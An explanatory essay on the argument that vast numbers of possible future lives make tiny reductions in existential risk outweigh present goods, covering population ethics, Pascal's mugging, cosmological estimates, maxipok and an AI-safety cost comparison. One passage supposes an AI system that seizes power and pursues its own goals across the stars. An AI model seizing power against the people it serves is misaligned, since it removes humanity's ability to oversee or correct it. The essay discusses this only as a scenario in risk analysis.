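# The use of astronomical numbers of future lives in the case for reducing existential risk

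## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Since 2003, several moral philosophers have argued that preventing human extinction should come before most other good causes because so many people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) first stated the argument in full, in a short article in the journal *Utilitas*. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be the first, second, third and fourth priority of utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend on similar grounds the broader thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Advocates have applied the argument to asteroids, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

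The core of it fits on one line:

value of an action, in lives = N × absolute risk reduction

N is the expected number of future lives that an existential catastrophe would prevent. The absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the action lowers the probability of that catastrophe. A fall from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one point. A fall from 0.01% to 0.009% also cuts the original risk by a tenth, but the absolute reduction is only a thousandth of a point, so it is worth a thousandth as much.

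The advocate then compares the product with the number of lives that the same money could save today. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-term charity, at roughly $4,000 for each death from malaria prevented. Their most cautious estimate of N is 10^14, and they consider an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. The product is 10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6, or a million lives. Saving a million people with bednets would cost $4 billion, if bednets remained as effective per dollar at that scale. By this reckoning, anyone who could achieve that reduction in risk for less than $4 billion would do more good than by spending the same money on bednets.

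Powers of ten simplify these calculations, but the quantities are hard to picture. A little over 8 billion people, or roughly 10^10, are alive now, and about 10^11 have ever lived. A future of 10^14 lives would therefore contain about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. Published values of N range from 10^14 to more than 10^50.

### Expected value

The multiplication comes from a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to pick the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a coastguard can send either a boat that is certain to save three people or a helicopter that has a one in ten chance of saving fifty and otherwise saves nobody. The boat's expected value is 3 lives, and the helicopter's is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 lives. A coastguard who follows the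 rule sends the helicopter, even though it will probably save nobody.

Over hundreds of rescues, that policy would work well, saving an average of about five lives a flight. Extinction can happen only once, so a defender of the argument cannot appeal to long-run averages in the same way and needs another reason to trust the rule. An action that lowers the risk by 10^-8 has only a one in a hundred million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, so the figure of a million lives above is not a forecast of how many it will save.

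Nobody can estimate these probabilities from a record of past extinctions, either. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) treats a probability as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. For someone who cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion, he explains, the cave is dangerous even if it is empty. He also warns that when an analysis puts the chance of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may well be higher, and that possibility may account for most of the real risk.

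### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom counts a civilisation as having destroyed its potential if it stagnates for good, reaches the height of technology but makes dismal use of it, or begins well and later ruins itself. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if our descendants changed so much that biologists would no longer call them *Homo sapiens*, that alone would not be an existential catastrophe.

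A disaster counts as an existential catastrophe only if its damage is permanent. The world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the twentieth century, and even a much worse disaster would fall outside the definition if humanity recovered from it. Existential risk as a whole need not be small, though the share of it that one donor or project could remove may be minute. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% total risk for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, but he conceded that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgment.

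### Parfit's three outcomes

The idea that extinction is uniquely bad is older than the calculations of future lives now used to support it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

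Parfit claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If only deaths mattered, he would be wrong. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills a further 80 million. His reason was that the 80 million survivors of the first war could continue human history, which the second war would end. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second.

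Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast amount of happiness that extinction would prevent. Others, who see little value in a sum of happiness, would point to the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, since the highest achievements in all of these probably lie in future centuries. Only the utilitarians' reason can be entered directly into the formula. Someone who values the achievements rather than the sum can think extinction uniquely terrible and still deny that a future with 10^30 people is a trillion times better than one with 10^18.

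Parfit's comparison also includes no probabilities. It ranks three outcomes, and a reader may accept the ranking without accepting that a one in a hundred million chance of averting the worst outcome is worth billions of dollars. That conclusion requires expected value as well as the ranking.

### Whether an uncreated life is a loss

The argument also needs a view about people who never come to exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so failing to add a happy life is a loss. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023) compares a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Each contains 1,000 units of welfare, so the total view ranks them equally. On the same view, extinction is a loss of all the welfare that future people would have had.

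Many people have the opposite intuition. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Person-affecting views build on that thought. On these views, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is worse off for never having been conceived. If only the people alive when the bombs fall count, Parfit's ranking is reversed, because the second war is worse than the first by 80 million deaths, while the first is worse than peace by 99 times as many.

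Extinction is still a disaster on such a view. Bostrom reckoned in 2003 that it would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion or so people then alive. He placed a loss of that size in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease: a very important concern, though one that has to compete with others. (He went on to argue that the figure could be far higher if people now living might survive to enjoy radically longer lives.)

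Person-affecting views differ over whom to count. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, separates presentism, which counts only people who exist now, from necessitarianism, which counts everyone who will exist whichever option we choose. A necessitarian therefore counts a child whose birth next year is already certain, but a presentist does not. Greaves thinks both views have unacceptable results. For example, if two possible populations are the same size and consist entirely of future people, a presentist has to call the two outcomes equally good, even if one population lives in bliss and the other in torment.

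The total view has an awkward consequence of its own, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion: for any world of flourishing people, some much larger world in which every life is barely worth living is better. As Greaves explains, several philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all the conditions that seem compelling at first, so accepting any theory means giving up at least one of them.

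The case for protecting the future does not depend on the pure total view. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill note that extinction is still a very great loss if extra lives add value only above some minimum level of welfare, provided that future people will usually exceed it. They say the same of the view that average welfare is what matters, if later generations will live better than earlier ones. But the average view gives a different reason, and under it the loss does not grow in proportion to the number of people. The value of reducing risk can be as large as N × risk reduction only if each additional life adds value however many there already are.

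### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values can lead to strange conclusions. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, since any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs a finite loss on Earth. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) showed that finite values can cause the same trouble. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion. With three, the number is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and with four it is unimaginably larger.

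The threat is almost certainly a lie. But the number fits in a short message, and adding a few symbols increases the supposed stakes far more than it reduces the story's credibility. Strict expected value therefore seems to favour paying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, was worried about a machine that calculated this way and had no instinct to laugh the stranger off. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

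Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue with numbers small enough to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal at first refuses, sensibly, because larger promises are less believable. But he then concedes, perhaps mistakenly, a one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger can now offer whatever reward he likes, and he offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands it over.

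Critics have called the argument from future lives Pascalian, which in the usual loose sense means that its conclusion rests on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous value. Some writers dislike this loose usage. The blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) calls it a bastardised version of the original problem, in which the probability is too small for anyone to care about.

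Fanaticism is the view that any chance of success, however tiny, is better than a modest good that is certain, if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines it precisely. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. If v is one life saved and ε is one in 10^100, expected value favours the gamble as soon as V exceeds 10^100 lives. The total view sets no upper limit on the value of a growing population, so a large enough V always exists in principle, and anyone who combines the total view with expected value has to accept fanaticism. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still support work to reduce extinction risk if the chance of success is not tiny.

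### Where AI comes in

Machine intelligence is one of several proposed causes of catastrophe. Bostrom listed it in 2013 beside advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule. The size of the future at stake is the same whichever of them ends it, and Greaves and MacAskill accordingly use one set of estimates of N for three different dangers. What changes is the amount of safety that they think money can buy:

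- **Asteroids:** $1.2 billion to detect the remaining large ones would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 300 billion.
- **Pandemics:** $250 billion for stronger healthcare systems would lower it by about 1 in 2.2 million.
- **AI:** $1 billion of well-aimed spending would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

The estimated benefit per dollar is far higher for AI than for asteroids, and the difference does not come from N, the number of future lives. The asteroid estimate draws on sky surveys and impact rates. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

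AI also fits the formula less neatly than an asteroid does. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the planet without people. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI system that seized power might settle other stars in pursuit of its own goals, with an enormous workforce of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. The future would then contain many lives, and the harm would depend on how badly they went. Bostrom describes a different possibility, in which the machines that replace us are not conscious and the future is wealthy but has nobody to enjoy it. The loss would then be close to the full N. Greaves and MacAskill avoid having to separate these cases by counting only AI catastrophes at least as bad as extinction.

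## How the number of possible future lives is estimated

Authors estimate how many people could live in the future by multiplying a population by the time it might last and dividing by the length of a life. Published estimates differ widely because authors disagree about where people could live and whether computers could have minds. They also count in different units. Bostrom alone has given a population at one moment (10^23 people), a rate (10^38 lives per century) and a quantity of experience (10^54 years of life). To get N from any of these figures, an author has to convert it into lives and then allow for the chance that those lives never come about.

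### People on Earth

The astronomer Carl Sagan made an early estimate while writing about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) assumed that the world's population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years and that humanity survives for ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, and with roughly 5 billion people alive at a time, that makes 500 trillion people (5 × 10^14). Sagan concluded that the stakes of extinction were a million times greater than those of a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions.

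Bostrom's smallest estimate in 2013 uses the lifetime of the planet instead. He followed Parfit in assuming that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and supposed that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. Multiplying these figures gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom's population is a fifth of Sagan's, but his period is a hundred times as long, so his total is twenty times as large.

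Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, multiplied their total by the chance that humanity lasts so long, a step that neither author above took. They assumed ten billion people in each century and a 0.1% chance of surviving for the full billion years. Ten million centuries at 10^10 people each would hold 10^17 lives, and 0.1% of that is 10^14. This is an expected value, which averages over a small chance of a huge population and a large chance of a much smaller one.

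Researchers disagree about how many people Earth can support. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard population model to two phases of past growth. In one fit, the world population reaches 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. The other gives 2.5 billion as the most that Earth might be able to maintain, which is still above Bostrom's figure of one billion. Replacing 10 billion people with 2.5 billion only cuts an estimate of 10^14 future lives to a quarter, though the gap is enormous for anyone planning food or water supplies.

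### People around other stars

The larger estimates start with Bostrom's 2003 article, in which he asked how many lives go unlived for each century that humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could sustain 10^10 people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. If each person lived for a century, there would be 10^23 lives per century. The total number of future lives would be this figure multiplied by the number of centuries the population lasted.

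Ten years later Bostrom extended the count to every star that spacecraft could ever reach. The expansion of the universe sets the limit. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the distance a traveller can cover from now on is

R = ∫ v / a(t) dt

where v is the traveller's speed and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to today. The expansion is accelerating, so a(t) grows ever faster and each further year of travel covers less ground on a map drawn at today's scale. The total therefore approaches a maximum even if the journey never ends. At the speed of light, the maximum is about 16.6 billion light-years. A fleet travelling steadily at half that speed would get half as far, and so reach an eighth of the volume. The astronomer Jeremy Heyl worked out the trajectory of an actual rocket in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*,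 and found that its crew could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of their own time, if they did not need to come back.

Bostrom used a radius of 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15.5 billion light-years. His other inputs are in a note to the paper. He combined the density of ordinary matter with a figure of one Sun-like star for every hundred solar masses of it, which gives about 3 × 10^19 stars in that volume. He assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet on which a billion people could live for a billion years. That gives 3 × 10^16 planets with 10^18 years of life each, for a total of 3 × 10^34 years. Bostrom rounds this to 10^34 years, or 10^32 lives of 100 years each.

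Bostrom called the habitability figures debatable, but thought an error of a few powers of ten would hardly matter to the conclusion. His figure of one habitable planet per thousand stars has held up fairly well. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of well over 250 million rocky planets in the Milky Way's habitable zones, the regions around stars where a planet could have liquid water. The galaxy has 100 to 400 billion stars, so that is also roughly one planet per thousand stars. But no survey has shown that a billion people could live on such a planet, let alone for a billion years.

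### Minds on computers

The totals are far larger still if computers could run conscious minds. Bostrom's 2003 calculation used estimates that one star could power 10^42 computer operations per second, given advanced nanotechnology, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^25 minds around each star. The supercluster's 10^13 stars could then support 10^38 minds at once, or 10^38 lives per century, which is a million billion times the biological figure.

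Both inputs are rough. The figure for stars came from the futurist Robert Bradbury. For brains, Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second to get 10^16 operations per second, an estimate described there as "handwavy". That is a tenth of Bostrom's figure. Comparing energy use gives some support to Bostrom's ratio of 10^25 minds per star. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and a brain uses about 20 watts, so sunlight could power 2 × 10^25 brains. Bostrom's ratio therefore requires computers about as energy-efficient as brains, powered by nearly all of a star's light.

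In 2013 Bostrom applied these figures to the whole reachable universe and assumed that stars last 5 billion years on average. Multiplying 3 × 10^19 stars by 10^25 minds per star and 5 × 10^9 years gives 1.5 × 10^54 years of experience, or about 10^52 lives.

The paper equates the 10^54 years with 10^71 computer operations, but that number of operations is too low. At 10^17 operations per second, 10^71 operations would keep one brain running for 10^54 seconds, or about 3 × 10^46 years. Bostrom's inputs give 10^54 years directly, and running minds for that long would take more than 10^78 operations. He seems to have multiplied years by operations per second without converting the years into seconds. The error doesn't affect the estimate of 10^52 lives.

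The best-known figure, 10^58 lives, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in the LessWrong post *How big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom first counts biological people. He supposes that 10% of stars have a planet that is or could be made habitable, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, or 10^16 lives of 100 years. An entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum puts the number of reachable stars at 10^18 to 10^20. The upper figure gives 10^20 × 0.1 × 10^16 = 10^35 lives. Bostrom then imagines surrounding the stars with solar collectors that power extremely efficient computers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, these computers could perform at least 10^85 operations in total. Simulating a 100-year life takes 10^27 operations, so that is enough for 10^58 lives.

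This is a million times the estimate Bostrom had published the year before. Nearly all of the increase comes from assuming that engineers could get over half a million times as much computing from each star. The number of stars also rises by a factor of about three, but a higher allowance of computing for each simulated life cancels that out.

Known physics allows far more than 10^58 lives. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom noted that computing takes less energy at lower temperatures. A civilisation that saved all its matter and energy until the universe had finished cooling could perform up to 10^121 operations, enough for more than 10^94 lives at his earlier rate of operations per life. He took the bound on operations from *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, in which the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that life cannot go on for ever in a universe like ours. If they are right,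 the number of future lives is finite.

### From possible lives to expected lives

Bostrom's figures describe how many people could exist. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, set out to estimate the expected number instead. He estimated a duration and a carrying capacity for several scenarios and built a model in which readers enter their own probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios:

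| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

For Earth, Newberry combined a United Nations projection of 11 billion people in 2100 with a lifespan of a million years, which is at the low end for a mammal species. That lifespan accounts only for natural causes of extinction. For the Solar System, he multiplied the 11 billion by two billion, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth. The result is roughly 2 × 10^19 people. He thought such a civilisation might last between a million years and five billion years, when the Sun will swell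 into a red giant, and took the midpoint of 2.5 billion years. This is 25 million centuries, which appears in the table rounded up in one row and down in the next. A galactic civilisation could continue until new stars stop forming, about ten trillion years from now. Newberry again took the midpoint, then halved it to allow for the possibility that space is unstable and will collapse.

For digital minds, he assumed that computers would turn energy into consciousness about as efficiently as a brain does and would receive 1% of the available sunlight. On Earth, that could support about 10^14 minds at a time.

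Newberry described the report as a working draft that probably contained errors, and at least one is large. He says he obtained the Milky Way's carrying capacity by multiplying the Solar System's by the number of stars, but 2 × 10^19 × 10^11 is 2 × 10^30, not the 10^25 he gives. His method would put the biological total for the galaxy near 10^41, a hundred thousand times the figure in the table. Greaves and MacAskill reprinted the number uncorrected, which suggests that the argument depends only loosely on its exact value.

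The supply of materials, rather than energy, may also be what limits the population. Mautner (2005) used the materials that living things need to estimate that the carbon-rich asteroids could yield 10^18 kilograms of living matter and the comets 10^25. Newberry's 2 × 10^19 people would weigh about 10^21 kilograms. The asteroids could supply only a thousandth of that, even with nothing set aside for crops, but the comets could supply it many times over if settlers could collect them.

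Greaves and MacAskill argue that any reasonable value for the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24, rather than adopting a row of the table as their main estimate. They add two lower values for readers who distrust speculative scenarios. The first, 10^18, comes from assigning a one in a billion chance to the biological Solar System scenario and no chance to anything larger. The second is the Earthbound figure of 10^14, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

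### Why the largest scenario dominates

An average over scenarios of such different sizes depends almost entirely on the biggest one. Suppose someone has a 0.01% credence, or degree of belief, that biological humans will fill the Milky Way, and is otherwise sure that humanity will stay on Earth. Using the totals in the table, the expected number of lives is

0.0001 × 10^36 + 0.9999 × 10^14 ≈ 10^32 + 10^14

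The first term is a billion billion times the second, which represents the Earthbound future. Doubling the population of that future, or setting it to zero, would barely change the answer, even though this person is almost certain that it is the future that will happen.

Pessimism about humanity's survival has little effect on the expected number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of no future people only halves that number. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would multiply the Earthbound estimate by a hundred.

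Newberry estimated the expected number of future lives using the credences of an "extremely conservative reader", who rules out settling the galaxy and gives settling the Solar System a one in ten thousand chance. He reports 10^28 lives. His inputs give about 10^23, which is still a billion times the Earthbound figure of 10^14. A sceptic would have to be far more certain than this reader that space settlement won't happen to bring the estimate close to the Earthbound figure. The essay *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* describes a future of 10^45 digital people across the Milky Way and calls the worldview built on it fanciful. An expected value calculation needs a probability for that future, even if many readers agree with the essay. Unless the probability is below 10^-31, that future adds more to the expected number of lives than 10^14 people on Earth would.

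Greaves and MacAskill think that confidence of that kind is unreasonable. They ask whether looking into the future and finding that our descendants had spread across many solar systems would be more surprising than winning the lottery. The odds of a big lottery jackpot are one in tens of millions, and even a one in 100 million chance of the biological Milky Way scenario would contribute 10^28 lives to the expected total, which makes their figure of 10^24 look cautious. But spreading across many solar systems is a much weaker claim than filling a galaxy to capacity and keeping it full for trillions of years. A reader could think the spread quite likely and still have no idea how probable the full scenario is.

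Whether large scenarios dominate the average also depends on how quickly credence falls as they get bigger. If a future with ten times as many people as another is half as likely, it adds five times as much to the average. If it is a hundred times less likely, it adds a tenth as much and no longer dominates. Nobody has data from which to measure the rate at which credence falls.

The Doomsday Argument, a statistical argument that Newberry attributes to Brandon Carter, does give a rate at which larger totals become less likely. If each of us has a random place in the order of all human births, there is a 10% chance that we are among the first tenth of people. Since about 10^11 people have been born so far, this implies a 10% chance that the total will exceed 10^12, a 1% chance that it will exceed 10^13, and so on.

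Newberry gives several reasons to discount the Doomsday Argument. Philosophers have disputed it for decades. On a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, our own existence is evidence that many people exist, which exactly cancels the Doomsday effect. The argument also provides only a starting probability, which should be revised using other evidence about our prospects. Newberry finally replies that even if the argument is sound, the expected population is infinite, because each tenfold increase in size is only a tenth as likely and so adds the same amount to the average. This reply requires a future with no upper limit on population. With a ceiling of 10^58 lives, the average is only about 10^13, which is below every total in the table. A reader who considered the Doomsday Argument conclusive would therefore have a principled reason to reject the enormous values of N, but few people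 who have studied it consider it conclusive.

### What is astronomy and what is assumption

Astronomers can measure the Sun's output, the lifetimes of stars and the rate at which the universe is expanding. The count of reachable stars is less exact. Arbital gives 4 × 10^20, about ten times the number implied by Bostrom's 2013 inputs. That difference is small because estimates of future lives span more than forty powers of ten. The rest of the range comes from assumptions about what our descendants will be able to do and will choose to do.

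The first assumption is that people will settle space. Newberry writes that the Voyager probes, launched in the 1970s, have already left the Solar System, and that published calculations show travel between galaxies is possible with standard physics. Greaves and MacAskill likewise know of no scientific obstacle. This evidence suggests that settlement is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will do it on the necessary scale.

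Other civilisations might settle some galaxies before humanity does. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives explicitly assumes that there are no other civilisations in the observable universe. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) calculates what would follow if astronomers saw a rival spreading rapidly. Humanity would lose access to some galaxies in nearly every plausible case, but the number it could still reach would vary by a factor of only about two, depending on whether the rival was nearby or as far away as is plausible. In reply to the objection that the universe may be full of such rivals, a commenter on LessWrong suggested dividing by 1,000 "or something", which would leave 10^55 lives.

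Counting digital minds requires two further assumptions: that a computer could be conscious, and that its welfare would matter as much as a person's. Greaves and MacAskill support the first by citing leading theories in the philosophy of mind on which consciousness does not depend on biology. Newberry relies partly on surveys in which experts expected AI to match human workers within decades, but he concedes that such a system need not be a person in the moral sense. More capable AI is therefore only weak evidence that digital minds belong in the estimate.

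Even if digital minds are conscious, it may not be clear how to count them. Newberry assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will remain a meaningful unit over billions of years. Another LessWrong commenter doubts this. Digital beings might be practically immortal and easy to copy, or live in swarms without clear individuals, so dividing their existence into 100-year lives could be arbitrary. Running one mind as a thousand identical copies multiplies the number of operations by a thousand, but whether it also multiplies the number of lives is a philosophical question.

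The estimates also leave out how good the lives would be. Bostrom expects future lives to be better than most lives today, as technology and moral progress remove disease, poverty and injustice. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge the worry that future lives might instead be bad overall. In that case survival would be worse than extinction, and a larger number of future lives would make it worse still.

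Newberry assumes in each row of his table that people fill the available space. He treats the time needed to do so as short, although it could be hundreds of thousands of years. But carrying capacity is only an upper limit on population. As Greaves and MacAskill note, richer societies tend to have fewer children, and some writers expect the world's population to shrink after about 2100 even if Earth has room for many more people.

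## How tiny reductions in risk came to outweigh present goods

In his 2003 article, Bostrom first compared two ways of helping the far future, settling space sooner and making sure that humanity survives to settle it, rather than comparing extinction with malaria or poverty. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster means losing about 10^29 potential lives, or more than 10^13 if only biological people count. A utilitarian might at first conclude that bringing technology forward by one second would do more good than almost any other philanthropy.

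Bostrom rejected that conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. He wrote that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Suppose that a settled universe would support a steady population for a billion years. Raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point would add 10 million years of lives in expectation, and a delay of 10 million years would lose the same number. Population size affects the gain and the loss equally, so the result is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10^23 people or 10^38. On the same assumptions, lowering the risk by only 10^-8 would make up for a ten-year delay.

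Because of this comparison, Bostrom said that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. The comparison shows why someone who cares about the far future should prefer safety to speed, but a donor choosing between safety and bednets also needs to know how many lives are at stake. Bostrom supplied that number ten years later.

### Bostrom's multiplication

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom started from his smallest estimate, 10^16 lives on Earth, and considered lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point:

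10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred times the value of saving a million people. He then repeated the calculation with 10^52 lives, nearly all of them digital minds. This time he allowed the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and he shrank the reduction in risk to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Someone who twice drew a name at random from everyone alive would have roughly that chance of picking the same chosen person both times. The product is still vast:

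10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

In the paper, however, Bostrom described the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20. Readers who tried to reproduce the calculation noticed that he had understated his own answer by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion that the reduction in risk outweighs any present-day good, because 10^20 lives is still more than ten billion times the number of people now alive.

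Bostrom then said that one might therefore value even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above any "ordinary" good, such as the certain saving of a billion lives. He added that saving a billion people would itself raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives. If N is 10^16, a change in risk of one in ten million matters as much as a billion lives. Anyone who fully accepted this reasoning would have to ask whether a billion extra survivors make catastrophe more or less likely before deciding whether saving them was good overall.

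He was more guarded than critics sometimes suggest. He presented the conclusion as something one might argue, and warned in a note that theories which add up value across people have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances.

### The maxipok rule

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it only has to ask which available action makes catastrophe least likely, and does not need to estimate N.

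Bostrom meant maxipok for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He denied that it holds absolutely, since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. The rule is meant to help altruists set priorities, because such unrestricted altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that achieve little. Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever we do, so the worst case is always extinction, and a follower of maximin might as well enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent.

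The most recent detailed criticism of maxipok comes from writers who share Bostrom's concern for the far future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth V provided humanity survives, its expected value is 0.99V, compared with 0.95V under the government. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government. A larger N doesn't make the government the better choice, because it multiplies the 5% loss as well as the 1% gain.

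Maxipok gives good advice if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless. The only way to make a large difference is then to make the very good futures more likely. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures divide this way, and he has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that suggestion with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care. On this view, reducing existential risk remains important, but it shares priority with efforts to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that could become permanent this century.

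Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample cannot refute it. Bostrom could accept the world government case and still maintain that people who follow maxipok will usually choose well. Whether he is right depends on how often people can make large, permanent changes to the future that fall short of catastrophe.

### The AI calculation

Greaves and MacAskill set out to show that society has at least one way of spending money that does far more good in the long run than the best near-term charity does now. They needed a specific project and its cost, which Bostrom's calculations don't include. Their benchmark was bednets, which save a life for every $4,000 spent, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compared this with spending on AI safety, which they took to include technical research and policy work.

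On their assumptions of a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from AI this century, and $1 billion of spending that removes 1% of it, the absolute risk reduction is

0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5 per $1 billion

A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so if every dollar contributes equally, each $100 lowers the risk by 10^-12. Multiplying by their three estimates of N gives the following results:

- **N = 10^24 (main estimate):** 10^12 lives per $100
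- **N = 10^18 (low estimate):** 10^6 lives per $100
- **N = 10^14 (restricted estimate):** 100 lives per $100

Even the last figure is 4,000 times what bednets achieve.

Both inputs are judgements, though surveys give the first some support. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 1,634 were invited and 352 responded. Asked about the long-run effect on humanity of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 20% to an extremely good one. The "Extremely Bad" category could include disasters short of extinction, and the question covered the long run rather than one century. Grace and colleagues also acknowledged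 that experts are not always good forecasters, citing a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

The other survey Greaves and MacAskill cite was taken at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks and also produced a median of 5%. They concede that people who choose to work on such risks are probably more worried than most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the same survey for pandemics in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), but called it informal and its estimates probably unreliable, because nobody had corrected for response bias or tested how well the participants judged probabilities.

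Greaves and MacAskill assumed 0.1%, a fiftieth of either median. In the more recent *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a majority of participants gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. Even a reader who distrusts all these surveys could consider 0.1% a modest assumption.

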